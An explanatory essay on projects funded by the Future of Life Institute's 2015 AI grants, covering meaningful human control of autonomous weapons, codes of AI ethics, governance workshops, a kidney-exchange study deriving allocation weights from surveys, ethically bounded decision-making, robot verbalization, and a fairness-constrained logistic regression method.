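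Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy enemy radars across a province over a week. On Monday she knows what is near the first radar, but she cannot know whether refugees will be camping next to the fifth one on Friday. Someone has to judge each strike if each is a separate attack, but her order on Monday is enough if the whole week is one attack. The law does not define how much territory or time a single attack may cover, so armies could use the word "attack" more and more broadly, weakening the law without breaking it. Roff and Moyes wanted governments to explicitly require human control to stop this, because they thought a promise to obey existing law would be too little.

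But Roff and Moyes did not define the limits of an attack either, and they left governments to negotiate how much predictability or information is sufficient. Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), complained that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Roff and Moyes had in a way conceded this when they wrote that "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the control they want. The openness probably helped the phrase spread, since governments could support it without giving up any particular weapon. The paper also asks for less than its title suggests in one detail, since the timely intervention may come from another machine where a weapon operates faster than people can react.

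Roff and Moyes gave a partial answer to Asaro's problem of responsibility. They argued that much of the confusion comes from treating weapons as agents. If weapons are tools, existing military law applies to the people who use them. Roff suggested comparing advanced weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. An officer who failed to train or care for such an animal properly would be guilty of dereliction of duty. This rule is milder than the one for tigers, whose keepers are liable for any harm the animals cause, however careful the keepers have been.

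For the database, Roff gathered public information on 284 systems from the largest manufacturers in the top five arms-exporting countries. According to Kumar, delegates at the UN talks usually mentioned only two or three existing weapons that seemed autonomous, such as Israel's Harpy, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for more data. Roff's slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), list 256 systems, apparently an earlier count. Of these, 31 percent were American, 27 percent Russian, and 5 percent each Chinese, German and French. These shares depend on what companies publish, so they are a poor guide to what each army owns.

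For most capacities, such as navigating or ranking targets, Roff recorded only whether a weapon had them. She then combined them into three weighted scores, each with a maximum of 1.

| Score | Main capacities |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, navigating, homing in on a target, persistence |
| Self-direction | Identifying, distinguishing, ranking and acquiring targets |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing data automatically, setting and changing goals, learning |

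Most "smart" weapons scored high on mobility and direction, but few had any self-determination. Roff expected this to change because armies wanted to give weapons vaguer tasks and have them adapt their plans along the way. Her results bear on the question, raised in the 2015 research priorities document, of whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a treaty. If autonomy consists of several capacities that weapons have in different combinations, any single line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons will be somewhat arbitrary. Roff's scores are also somewhat arbitrary because they depend on the weights she chose.

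Roff and Moyes each spoke at a Red Cross expert meeting in March 2016 and at the UN talks in Geneva that April, which were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They returned in December for the treaty's review conference, where Canada hosted an event for them. Roff wrote a second paper for the conference, which is summarised in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016). In it she went further, arguing that weapons capable of learning would be unacceptable because commanders could not know what effects they would have.

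Governments set up a formal expert group at the same conference. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, found that most delegations to the group stressed the importance of human control, and that some explicitly called for a requirement of meaningful human control. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the grant, because the phrase was already popular in Geneva and Article 36 would have promoted it anyway. The grant paid for a detailed account of what meaningful human control might require, and for evidence about weapons that armies already had. Because of that evidence, Roff's project is the one most concerned with the present, although her objection to weapons that learn was mainly about future ones. The expert group's latest mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and report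 to another review conference in late 2026.

### Boddington's book on codes of ethics

Wooldridge received $125,000 for a project with two other Oxford researchers, the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington. They planned to lay the basis for their code of AI research ethics by learning from medicine, where such codes are long established.

The project's main result was the book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Boddington, 2017). The project did not produce a finished code, and Boddington expected the book to show how difficult it is to write one.

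Boddington's central argument, described in *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar, 2016), is that a professional code assumes professionals can control the results of their work. An engineer whose building falls down may not plead ignorance, because engineers are supposed to be able to calculate whether a building will stand. Doctors know less about their drugs, but people accept the remaining risk. AI researchers often cannot explain how their systems reach decisions, so they could honestly say that they had not foreseen a mistake. Asaro found the same gap in liability law, and a professional code does not close it. As a fallback, Boddington proposed that researchers who cannot guarantee control should at least tell people what they know, what they don't know and what the risks are.

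To illustrate the danger, Kumar described a program from the company Northpointe that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The case fits Boddington's argument only loosely, because judges were unable to inspect the program mainly due to commercial secrecy about its formula. The project's 2015 summary had not mentioned racial bias in automated decisions, but FLI's account of the project included it by the summer of 2017, when the institute appears to have added an article on Boddington to Kumar's 2016 profile.

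Boddington also warned that codes can make a situation worse. The University of Oxford's *Developing codes of ethics for AI* raises the questions of who writes a code, whom it is for and who enforces it. Boddington wanted outsiders involved, since citizens' groups and dissenting doctors had helped to keep medicine honest. She preferred concrete rules to declarations of values. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *Rage for and Against the Machine*, she called the Asilomar AI Principles "very vague and aspirational". The principles came out of a conference that FLI, her funder, organised in January 2017.

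She thought more highly of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, and joined its initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. According to the University of Oxford, the initiative's planned standards covered algorithmic bias, transparency and the control of personal data. Hundreds of people took part, so her contribution to the standards is hard to isolate. The Oxford team also ran a workshop in New York in July 2016 on the law of self-driving cars, the ethics of automated trading and superintelligence. These topics reflected the scope of the project, which dealt mostly with the present and less with the distant future.

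### Wallach's workshops and the plan for a world congress

Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had attended the San Juan conference and thought it lacked people from machine ethics, engineering ethics and the study of accidents in complex systems. He and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman proposed a series of workshops to bring people from these fields together with AI researchers. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, received $180,000 to host the workshops. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined as a fourth chair.

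The centre held three two-day workshops between autumn 2015 and spring 2018, each with 20 to 25 participants. Participants included Yann LeCun, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several other FLI grantees. They discussed the safety of existing systems, the control of future superintelligence, and whether work on the first prepares for the second. The final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* (Wallach, Gomes and colleagues), came out in 2018, with public events in New York and at Yale that December.

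The Hastings group agreed to set aside unemployment, autonomous weapons and "explicitly legal concerns", because other groups were giving these subjects more serious attention. Wallach and colleagues recalled that algorithmic bias had received little or no attention in San Juan or at the first workshop, but had become central within two years. By then organisations such as AI Now, a research institute in New York, were publishing long reports on it, and the Hastings group decided not to repeat their work. This is direct testimony about how the 2015 program came to omit fairness, and it shows that a subject can disappear from a funder's output even when the people involved consider it important.

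Wallach and Marchant's governance proposals for the report do mention bias. The two wanted companies to set up technology review boards, which would examine a product's likely effects on society before release and continue to monitor it afterwards. Each board would include an ethics officer with access to the company's directors. The first of several reasons they gave for the boards was that companies overlook harm they haven't looked for. Their example was a lending system that discriminated by race even though its data did not record applicants' race.

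Wallach and Marchant's larger proposal was a "governance coordinating committee". They argued that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and that too many bodies were already writing rules for AI without knowing of each other's work. The committee would collect the existing rules, point out gaps and bring the relevant organisations together to fill them, but it would not make law. Ryan Calo had proposed a government commission for robotics. Wallach and Marchant thought government oversight was necessary but not sufficient.

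The committee would rely mostly on "soft law", meaning standards, codes of conduct and other rules that governments do not enforce directly. Marchant admitted that weak enforcement was its "Achilles' heel", and he and Wallach looked for indirect ways to enforce such rules. If a company publicly promises to follow a code and then ignores it, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the broken promise as deception. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that does not follow a standard. Journals and grant-makers can impose similar conditions.

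Courts can use soft law too, so the workshops did contribute something to the liability problem. Judges can use a recognised standard to decide what reasonable care requires. Suppose the makers of shopping programs had agreed to test whether their products buy from unlicensed sellers. A company that skipped the test could hardly tell the sick brother that nobody had foreseen the danger, but it would have a good defence if it had passed. This would not help the victim of a harm that no standard covers, which was Asaro's hardest case.

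Wallach and Marchant left open who would pay for the committee, who would choose its staff and whether it would belong to a government. When they wrote, no country had created one. The workshop participants still wanted to try the idea internationally. Wallach suggested a world congress on AI governance in 2020 or 2021. The others found this too slow, and the final report recommended November 2019. About 70 people from companies, governments and other organisations endorsed that date at a planning meeting in New York in September 2018.

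World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)* records that the organisers scheduled the congress for Prague in April 2020, postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic, and then replaced it with two online events in spring 2021. The first event included a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, according to ICGAI's *Events*. There is little sign that the new international body was created.

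Wallach and colleagues considered the network of people their main achievement. They pointed to participants who went on to influential work, including Francesca Rossi, who helped found an annual conference on AI, ethics and society, and John Havens, who ran the IEEE initiative that Boddington joined. Havens wrote that he had learned a great deal at the first workshop, but he already had his IEEE post by then, and Rossi was an established researcher with her own FLI grant. Wallach and colleagues themselves called the workshops' influence "impossible to measure".

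## Four 2015 grants on moral judgment and explanation in machines

Four other grantees, all computer scientists, worked on the behaviour of the machine itself. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University, Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted to make software respect moral considerations. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted robots to explain their decisions. Their grants totalled $875,000, about 13 percent of the program's funding. All four first had to turn a moral or legal demand into something a program can compute.

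### Conitzer's two routes to moral software

Conitzer worked with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. In his project summary, he complained that most AI systems judged actions only by their consequences, while people also consider rights, promises, motives and family roles.

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged the FLI grant and described two ways to include moral considerations in AI decisions. One was to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect several parties. In the trust game, a woman with $100 can pass some of it to a man, and the experimenter triples whatever she passes. If she passes $50, he gets $150 and may return as much as he likes. If both players are purely selfish, he will return nothing, so she passes nothing. Real players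 usually share, probably in part because keeping everything would feel like a betrayal. Conitzer had earlier helped to design a method that solves the game, changes the man's goals so that he wants her to get back at least what she gave, and solves it again.

A game-theoretic model does not capture some moral differences. If a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another, the model represents the two options identically, though many people think diverting the train is worse. Conitzer and colleagues suggested labelling one option at each decision as passive to mark this difference.

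The other route was machine learning, in which researchers describe each dilemma as a list of features, ask people what they would do, and fit a model to the answers. The Duke team tried this on kidney allocation.

### The kidney-exchange study

A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors. A program treats each patient and donor as a pair, works out which donors are compatible with which patients, and looks for closed loops of swaps. Loops usually contain at most two to four pairs, because surgeons must do all the operations at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Many exchanges give some transplants more weight than others, and a committee often sets these weights in an ad hoc way that outsiders cannot follow.

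In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, including Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong, derived the weights from ordinary people's judgments instead. The funders included FLI, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the US National Science Foundation.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, was named 53 times as something to consider, and general health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth with only 18 mentions, so the team kept the first three. Age led partly because the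 instructions had used it as an example.

The team then gave each feature two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each decided which patient in every pair should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
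| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

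The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. If patient *i* has score *p<sub>i</sub>* and patient *j* has score *p<sub>j</sub>*, the model gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *i* as

*p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*)

For the top two patients this is 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81 percent. A computer looks for the eight scores that best fit all the choices. Freedman and colleagues warned against reading too much into the gaps between scores. The top patient's score is four times the next one's because few people preferred the second, which does not mean that saving the first is four times as important.

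They also fitted a simpler model in which each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. The published table seems to list these results in the wrong rows, because the score printed for a 70-year-old with no other drawback is exactly what the model should give a 30-year-old with two drawbacks. In the corrected order, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. The products of these numbers are fairly close to the scores above, so three separate weights describe the group's choices quite well.

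The matching program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, ignoring the scores. Among the solutions that treat that many patients, it then picks the one with the highest total score. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, but not with both. An ordinary program chooses arbitrarily, but this one would choose a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 70-year-old. It would never match two high-scoring patients instead of three low-scoring ones. The researchers had not asked anybody to compare two patients with three, so they thought it wrong to use the scores for such choices.

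They tested the program by simulating five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, the program matched all eight kinds of patient at about this rate, but with them it matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

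Breaking ties can therefore largely decide whether a hard-to-match patient gets a kidney. The exact scores hardly mattered, though. The team replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 and got nearly the same matches, so a plain ranking of the eight patients would have worked as well.

Freedman and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and did not recommend that any exchange use their weights. A real exchange would need to consider more than two ages, get medical advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer, and seek the views of patients, donors and surgeons.

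### Whether a popular rule is a just one

One objection is that majority support in a survey does not make a rule just. Seth Baum, who had his own 2015 grant for modelling routes to superintelligence, developed a version of this objection in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which FLI also partly funded. He argued that society has no single collective view for a machine to learn. The machine's designers must first decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. The machine cannot make these moral decisions for them, because the decisions determine how it learns.

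Even combining the answers by majority vote can fail. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no ranking agrees with every majority.

The kidney study involved all three of Baum's decisions. It counted the views of online workers, few of whom were likely to need a kidney. They had to choose one of two patients and could not rate their claims as equal. The team then combined the answers into one ranking, and because only the order mattered, a narrow majority had almost as much effect as an overwhelming one. People who thought age irrelevant had no influence on a tie once the others had outvoted them.

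Conitzer's team had already answered a related worry, that a machine trained on human judgments could never be more moral than humans. They argued that combining many people's views might produce better judgments than any one person's, because individual mistakes would be "washed out in the aggregate". A learning program might also reject some of the judgments it learned from or find principles that nobody had noticed.

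This works for mistakes that differ from person to person. If most people share a prejudice, surveying more people only measures the prejudice more precisely. Age had the largest effect in the kidney study, and the survey cannot show whether people thought a younger patient would benefit for longer or simply cared less about older patients. Baum also pointed out that anyone who says a crowd gets better results needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd.

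People often show racial and gender bias that they reject, so Freedman and colleagues left out features that most people consider irrelevant, such as race. They admitted that subtler bias could remain. For example, penalizing heavy drinking would disadvantage a community where it was more common.

The survey is easier to defend when compared with current practice. Somebody has to set the weights, and a survey at least makes public who was asked and what they answered. A committee would also face Baum's three decisions, and he accepted that designers who choose an ethical theory themselves face similar ones. His argument shows that a survey does not spare designers from moral decisions. Freedman and colleagues did not think it did, and wrote that AI researchers have a responsibility to understand what the weights will do.

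Later research found more problems with the survey method. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about similar choices. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they expected the patient to neglect the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for past behaviour. A survey would record the same answer from both groups, though only the first group should change its answer if the patient has stopped drinking. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum of weights cannot express. One cared whether a patient had children, but not whether the patient had one or two. Four participants changed their minds during the interview. Keswani and colleagues suggested adding discussion to surveys, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.

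In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) objected to asking people to choose between two patients because they thought it confuses means with ends, and cited the kidney study as an example. They argued that people should instead say what they want the whole system to achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or fairer access, and a computer should then search for the policy that best achieves it. The kidney results support this objection. People chose between patients 8,092 times, but nobody asked them whether they wanted a system that helps one kind of patient nearly twice as often as another.

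Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant roughly 40 questions about such overall results for heart transplants and combined the answers into one measure of success. By that measure, their policy did 95 percent as well as the best possible policy with hindsight, compared with 66 percent for current American policy. Baum would still want to know whose answers went into the measure.

### Rossi's limits on what a group may choose

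Conitzer's study used people's preferences as the moral rule, while Rossi wanted moral rules to restrict what preferences could decide. In her abstract, she proposed writing basic ethical "laws" as constraints on a system's actions, with priorities for cases where the laws conflict (Future of Life Institute, 2023). When the system could not be sure of an action's effects, it would keep the risk of breaking a law below a set limit.

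Rossi was mainly interested in decisions that several people, or people and machines, make together. In slides that MIRI put online, Rossi shows how to merge a person's preferences with a moral ordering of the same options. Preferences decide only where the moral ordering allows. Rossi also asks where in a vote morality should come in.

Suppose three passengers in a self-driving minibus vote on the route. Two want the short road past a school, and the third wants the ring road because children are just leaving class. If a rule against passing schools at that hour binds the whole group, the bus takes the ring road. If each passenger's vote instead combines their preferences with only their own morals, and the first two have no moral objection to the short road, it wins two to one. The group rule limits what the majority can choose, though somebody has to write it, while the second method lets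 the majority decide how much ethics counts.

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, a paper by Rossi and colleagues, turned this into a procedure. It expresses both a person's preferences and the ethical principles as CP-nets, compact diagrams of conditional preferences such as "if it rains, I would rather take the bus". Each diagram implies an ordering of the options, and the procedure measures the distance between the two orderings to check whether the preferences are close enough to the principles. In the experiments, following the principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences. This result must depend on how often the two conflict, because a principle that forbids what someone wants most leaves them with an option they like less.

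It is uncertain how much of this work the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for. In its list of 2016 publications, FLI credits four papers to Rossi's grant. One is an essay in *Science* on driverless cars by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In another, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), Greene, Rossi and colleagues argued that people would trust machines more if the machines behaved as ethically as other people in the same situation. This second paper, which set out a research agenda more than a working system, won an award for innovative ideas at a major AI conference.

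Rossi kept to the same idea in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, where Rossi and Mattei (2018) wrote that an AI system needs some freedom to choose how to reach a goal, and that ethical principles should limit that freedom. Both worked at IBM by then, so this paper and the work on CP-nets may have had other funding.

### Weld's planners and Veloso's robots

Weld's problem arises because a planning algorithm compares plans only by the criteria its designers specified. Suppose a robot has to fetch a book and a vase stands on the shortest path. If those criteria don't cover the vase, the plan that breaks it scores higher than the plan that goes around it.

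Weld and Oren Etzioni had proposed two kinds of rule for this in 1994. One forbids a plan from ever disturbing a given thing. The other allows the disturbance if the plan undoes it by the end, so a robot could move the vase and then move it back. The technical abstract that the Future of Life Institute published for the 2015 project is more ambitious, calling for a set of "agent ethics", meaning social norms that people could trust a machine never to break knowingly, even when it is uncertain what its actions will do.

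The word "knowingly" limits the promise, because a planner can avoid only the harm it predicts. Peter Asaro's hardest liability cases concerned harm that nobody had foreseen. A list of norms also has to define harm in terms a robot can detect, which Weld acknowledged in the abstract by calling for a better link between the machine's vocabulary and the world. It is hard to say what came of the project, since the Future of Life Institute's list of papers for 2016 includes none from Weld's grant.

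The same list has two papers by Veloso's team on "verbalization", in which a mobile robot describes in words what it has done. The first introduced settings that adjust the description, so that different people can get different accounts of the same trip. A visitor might want to know only that the robot came up from the second floor, while an engineer might want every turn and delay.

This could help with accountability, but a court would need more. In Asaro's example, a shopping program bought a prescription drug from an unlicensed seller. If the program had recorded that it chose the seller on price alone and never checked for a licence, the sick brother would have good evidence that the design was defective. But the record would not settle whether the company or his sister should pay, and the company might refuse to hand it over. A description of what a machine did can also leave out why,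 or give a reason that played no part in the decision. Keswani and colleagues similarly warned that, in moral software, explanations produced after the fact are unlikely to show that a complex model reasons as people do.

### How much of this was alignment research

One way to tell whether a problem belongs to technical alignment or ethics is to ask whether it would remain if the machine did exactly what its designers or users intended.

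Conitzer's problem remains even when a system does what people want, because a kidney exchange could carry out its committee's wishes perfectly and still treat old patients unjustly. Rossi's problem also remains, since her rules were meant to stop a group from getting something it wanted. These two grants made up a little over half of the money and were mainly ethics work.

Weld's problem mostly disappears if the robot does what its owner wants, since hardly anyone who sends a robot for a book wants a broken vase. Weld's social norms still matter when the owner does not care about the vase, perhaps because it is a neighbour's. His grant was mostly early alignment research described in ethical terms, though it is listed under machine ethics in the program's totals. Veloso's grant stays under technical safety, because a robot can describe a harmful plan as clearly as a harmless one.

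The projects' methods overlap more than their aims. Stuart Russell's project on learning what people want and the Duke survey both tried to infer people's values from their choices. AI companies now use the Bradley-Terry model to train chatbots from people's choices between pairs of answers. The model dates from the 1950s, so the companies could have adopted it without drawing on the Duke project.

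The people overlapped too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (2016), Rossi took part in a 22-day series of talks and workshops on robust and beneficial AI at MIRI, which worked on controlling superintelligence.

The label for the kidney research changed within a few years. The 2015 grant was for building "ethics" into AI, but *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which reused the Duke survey data, aimed to "align" an algorithm with human values. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) modelled how people reach such decisions.

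Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described their work in *Who Gets the Kidney?* as a study of "Human-AI Alignment". John Dickerson had also worked on the 2020 study. His team gave kidney choices, including ones based on the Duke profiles, to language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one set of 14 choices, about 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.2 to 6 percent. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when given the option. Dickerson and colleagues worried that such decisiveness hides reasonable disagreement, a concern much like Baum's about combining people's views.

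## Fairness research paid for by grants for safer machine learning

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made none of its 37 grants in 2015 for fairness research, but some of the money supported such work anyway. The clearest case is the $134,247 grant to Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, for "Towards Safer Inductive Learning". The project aimed to keep machine-learning programs from making overconfident predictions in new conditions. *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2019), which Ziebart wrote with three others, presented a method for treating groups such as women and men fairly. The paper credited the US National Science Foundation and the "FLI-RFP-AI1 program", FLI's 2015 call.

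### Two definitions of a fair decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Fairness researchers compare how it treats groups that differ in a protected attribute. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper on a software toolkit for measuring bias, gives race, gender, caste and religion as examples. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough, because a classifier can often infer it from the rest. Researchers therefore set conditions on the classifier's decisions.

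Let *A* be the applicant's group, *Y* what the applicant would really do (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting) and *Ŷ* the bank's decision (1 for approval). Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group *a*:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1)

Equalized odds requires the same approval rate in every group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. For every *a* and for both values of *y*:

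P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*)

A weaker version, equalized opportunity, applies this condition only to people who would repay.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in group 1 would repay but only 30 in group 2. The table shows whom the bank approves under three rules.

| Rule | Group 1: repayers, defaulters | Group 2: repayers, defaulters | Approval rates |
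|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 60 of 60, 0 of 40 | 30 of 30, 0 of 70 | 60% and 30% |
| Equal approval rates | 45 of 60, 0 of 40 | 30 of 30, 15 of 70 | 45% and 45% |
| Equal error rates | 48 of 60, 8 of 40 | 24 of 30, 14 of 70 | 56% and 38% |

Perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because the groups' approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Equal approval rates satisfy demographic parity, but the bank then turns away a quarter of the applicants in group 1 who would repay and none of those in group 2. Under the last rule, the bank makes mistakes, approving 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in both groups. This satisfies equalized odds, but the approval rates still differ by 18 points.

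The bank cannot avoid this choice by using a better rule. If it approves a share *t* of repayers and a share *f* of defaulters in both groups, then a group in which a share *p* would repay has an approval rate of *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Two groups with different values of *p* can have the same approval rate only if *t* equals *f*, which means the bank is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer.

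Equal error rates also conflict with calibration, which here means that approved applicants default equally often in both groups. Under the last rule, 14 percent of approved applicants in group 1 default, and 37 percent in group 2. In *Bayesian Fairness*, Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2017) extended an earlier proof that the two conditions are incompatible, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups that do not differ in the outcome.

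These conflicts explain much of the argument over the program that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the program wrongly labeled people high-risk at different rates depending on their race, which violates equalized odds. Which condition matters most is a moral question, and the answer may depend on why the groups differ.

### A game between a predictor and an adversary

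The method developed by Ziebart's group starts from logistic regression, a standard technique that turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability. A computer chooses the weights that give the lowest log loss on past cases. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to what happened. If an applicant repays, a program that gave repayment a 90 percent chance has a loss of 0.11 and one that gave it a 10 percent chance has a loss of 2.30, so log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

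Statisticians already knew that logistic regression is the solution to a game. A predictor assigns each applicant a probability of repaying and tries to make the log loss small, while an adversary chooses how likely each applicant really is to repay and tries to make it large. If the adversary could choose anything, the predictor's best strategy would be to give everyone 50 percent, so the adversary's choices must match certain statistics of the training data, such as the average income of people who repaid. The predictor's best strategy is then exactly logistic regression. This suits a project on overconfidence because the predictor prepares for the worst case that the evidence allows.

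Rezaei and colleagues added a restriction on the predictor, which must now choose from the set Γ of rules that satisfy a fairness condition. The adversary still chooses from the set Ξ of possibilities that match the data. If P stands for the predictor's probabilities and Q for the adversary's, the game is

min<sub>P ∈ Γ</sub> max<sub>Q ∈ Ξ</sub> E[−log P(*Ŷ* | *X*, *A*, *Y*)]

where *X* is the applicant's features and E is the average over the training cases, with decisions drawn from Q. Without the fairness condition, both players settle on the same probabilities. With it they usually cannot, because the adversary has to match data that do not satisfy the condition.

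The solution is logistic regression with a ceiling on one group's predicted probabilities and a floor on the other's. For demographic parity, the group with the higher average has the ceiling *p*<sub>1</sub>/λ and the other has the floor 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>/λ, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the groups' shares of the data and λ measures how strong the fairness adjustment has to be. If the groups are equally large and λ is 0.625, the ceiling is 0.8 and the floor is 0.2. An applicant in the first group with a probability of 0.93 drops to 0.8, and one in the other with a probability of 0.05 rises to 0.2. Applicants who are within their group's limit keep their original probability.

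To find the limits, the computer takes a set of weights, sorts the probabilities in each group and moves the ceiling and floor until the two averages match. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and repeats the process. Because the problem is convex, the computer cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall, as it can with some competing methods.

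Under equalized odds, the limits also depend on whether an applicant would repay, which the bank does not know when it decides. Rezaei and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of repayment from the adversary's probabilities and averaged over the two possibilities.

An older method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues randomly flips some of a finished classifier's decisions, so two identical applicants can get different answers. The ceiling and floor avoid this, and for demographic parity they never put a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one in the same group.

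But the guarantee covers average probabilities, not final decisions. If a bank approves everyone above 50 percent, adding a ceiling of 0.8 and a floor of 0.2 would not change its decisions unless the weights also changed. The method also requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made. Rezaei and colleagues thought this was realistic for many uses, but American lenders, for example, are not allowed to consider race.

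### Tests on income, reoffending and the bar exam

The group tested the method on three datasets that fairness researchers often use.

| Dataset | People | What the program predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, from a US census | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| COMPAS, from ProPublica | 6,167 | Reoffending | Race (white or non-white) |
| Law school study | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (white or black) |

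They split each dataset at random 20 times, each time training on 70 percent of the people and testing on the rest. They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression, which ignores fairness, and with four other ways to make a classifier fair. Of those four, one changes the mix of the training data, two build fairness into the training, and Hardt's corrects the finished decisions.

For demographic parity on the income data, the new method had, on average, the lowest error and the smallest violation of the methods designed to be fair, though it made slightly more errors than ordinary logistic regression. On the reoffending data it had the best trade-off between error and fairness. The bar exam results were less clear, but no other method was significantly better on both measures. For equalized odds, it again had the best trade-off on income and reoffending and was competitive on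 the bar exam. Hardt's correction was about as fair or fairer, but made significantly more errors.

The method took about 5 seconds on the income data, while the two other methods that build fairness into training took 80 and 100 seconds.

These are good results for a method paper, but they come from historical data. They did not affect anyone's loan, and they cannot show how people would respond to such a system.

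### Why a minority resembles a changed population

In 2014 Ziebart and a co-author had already applied the same kind of game to a safety problem called covariate shift, which arises when a program is used on a different mix of cases from the one it was trained on. A bank that trained its program on city applicants would face this problem if it opened branches in the countryside.

In the fairness paper, Rezaei and colleagues had to impose fairness as a separate condition because the adversary alone does not make the predictor fair. Without that condition, the game produces ordinary logistic regression. Their paper shows that the same tools are useful for both robustness and fairness, but not that a robust program is automatically fair.

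The connection is closer in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). Percy Liang of Stanford, a co-author, had his own 2015 grant from FLI for work on failure detection and robustness, but the paper credits "an Open Philanthropy Project Award" and not FLI.

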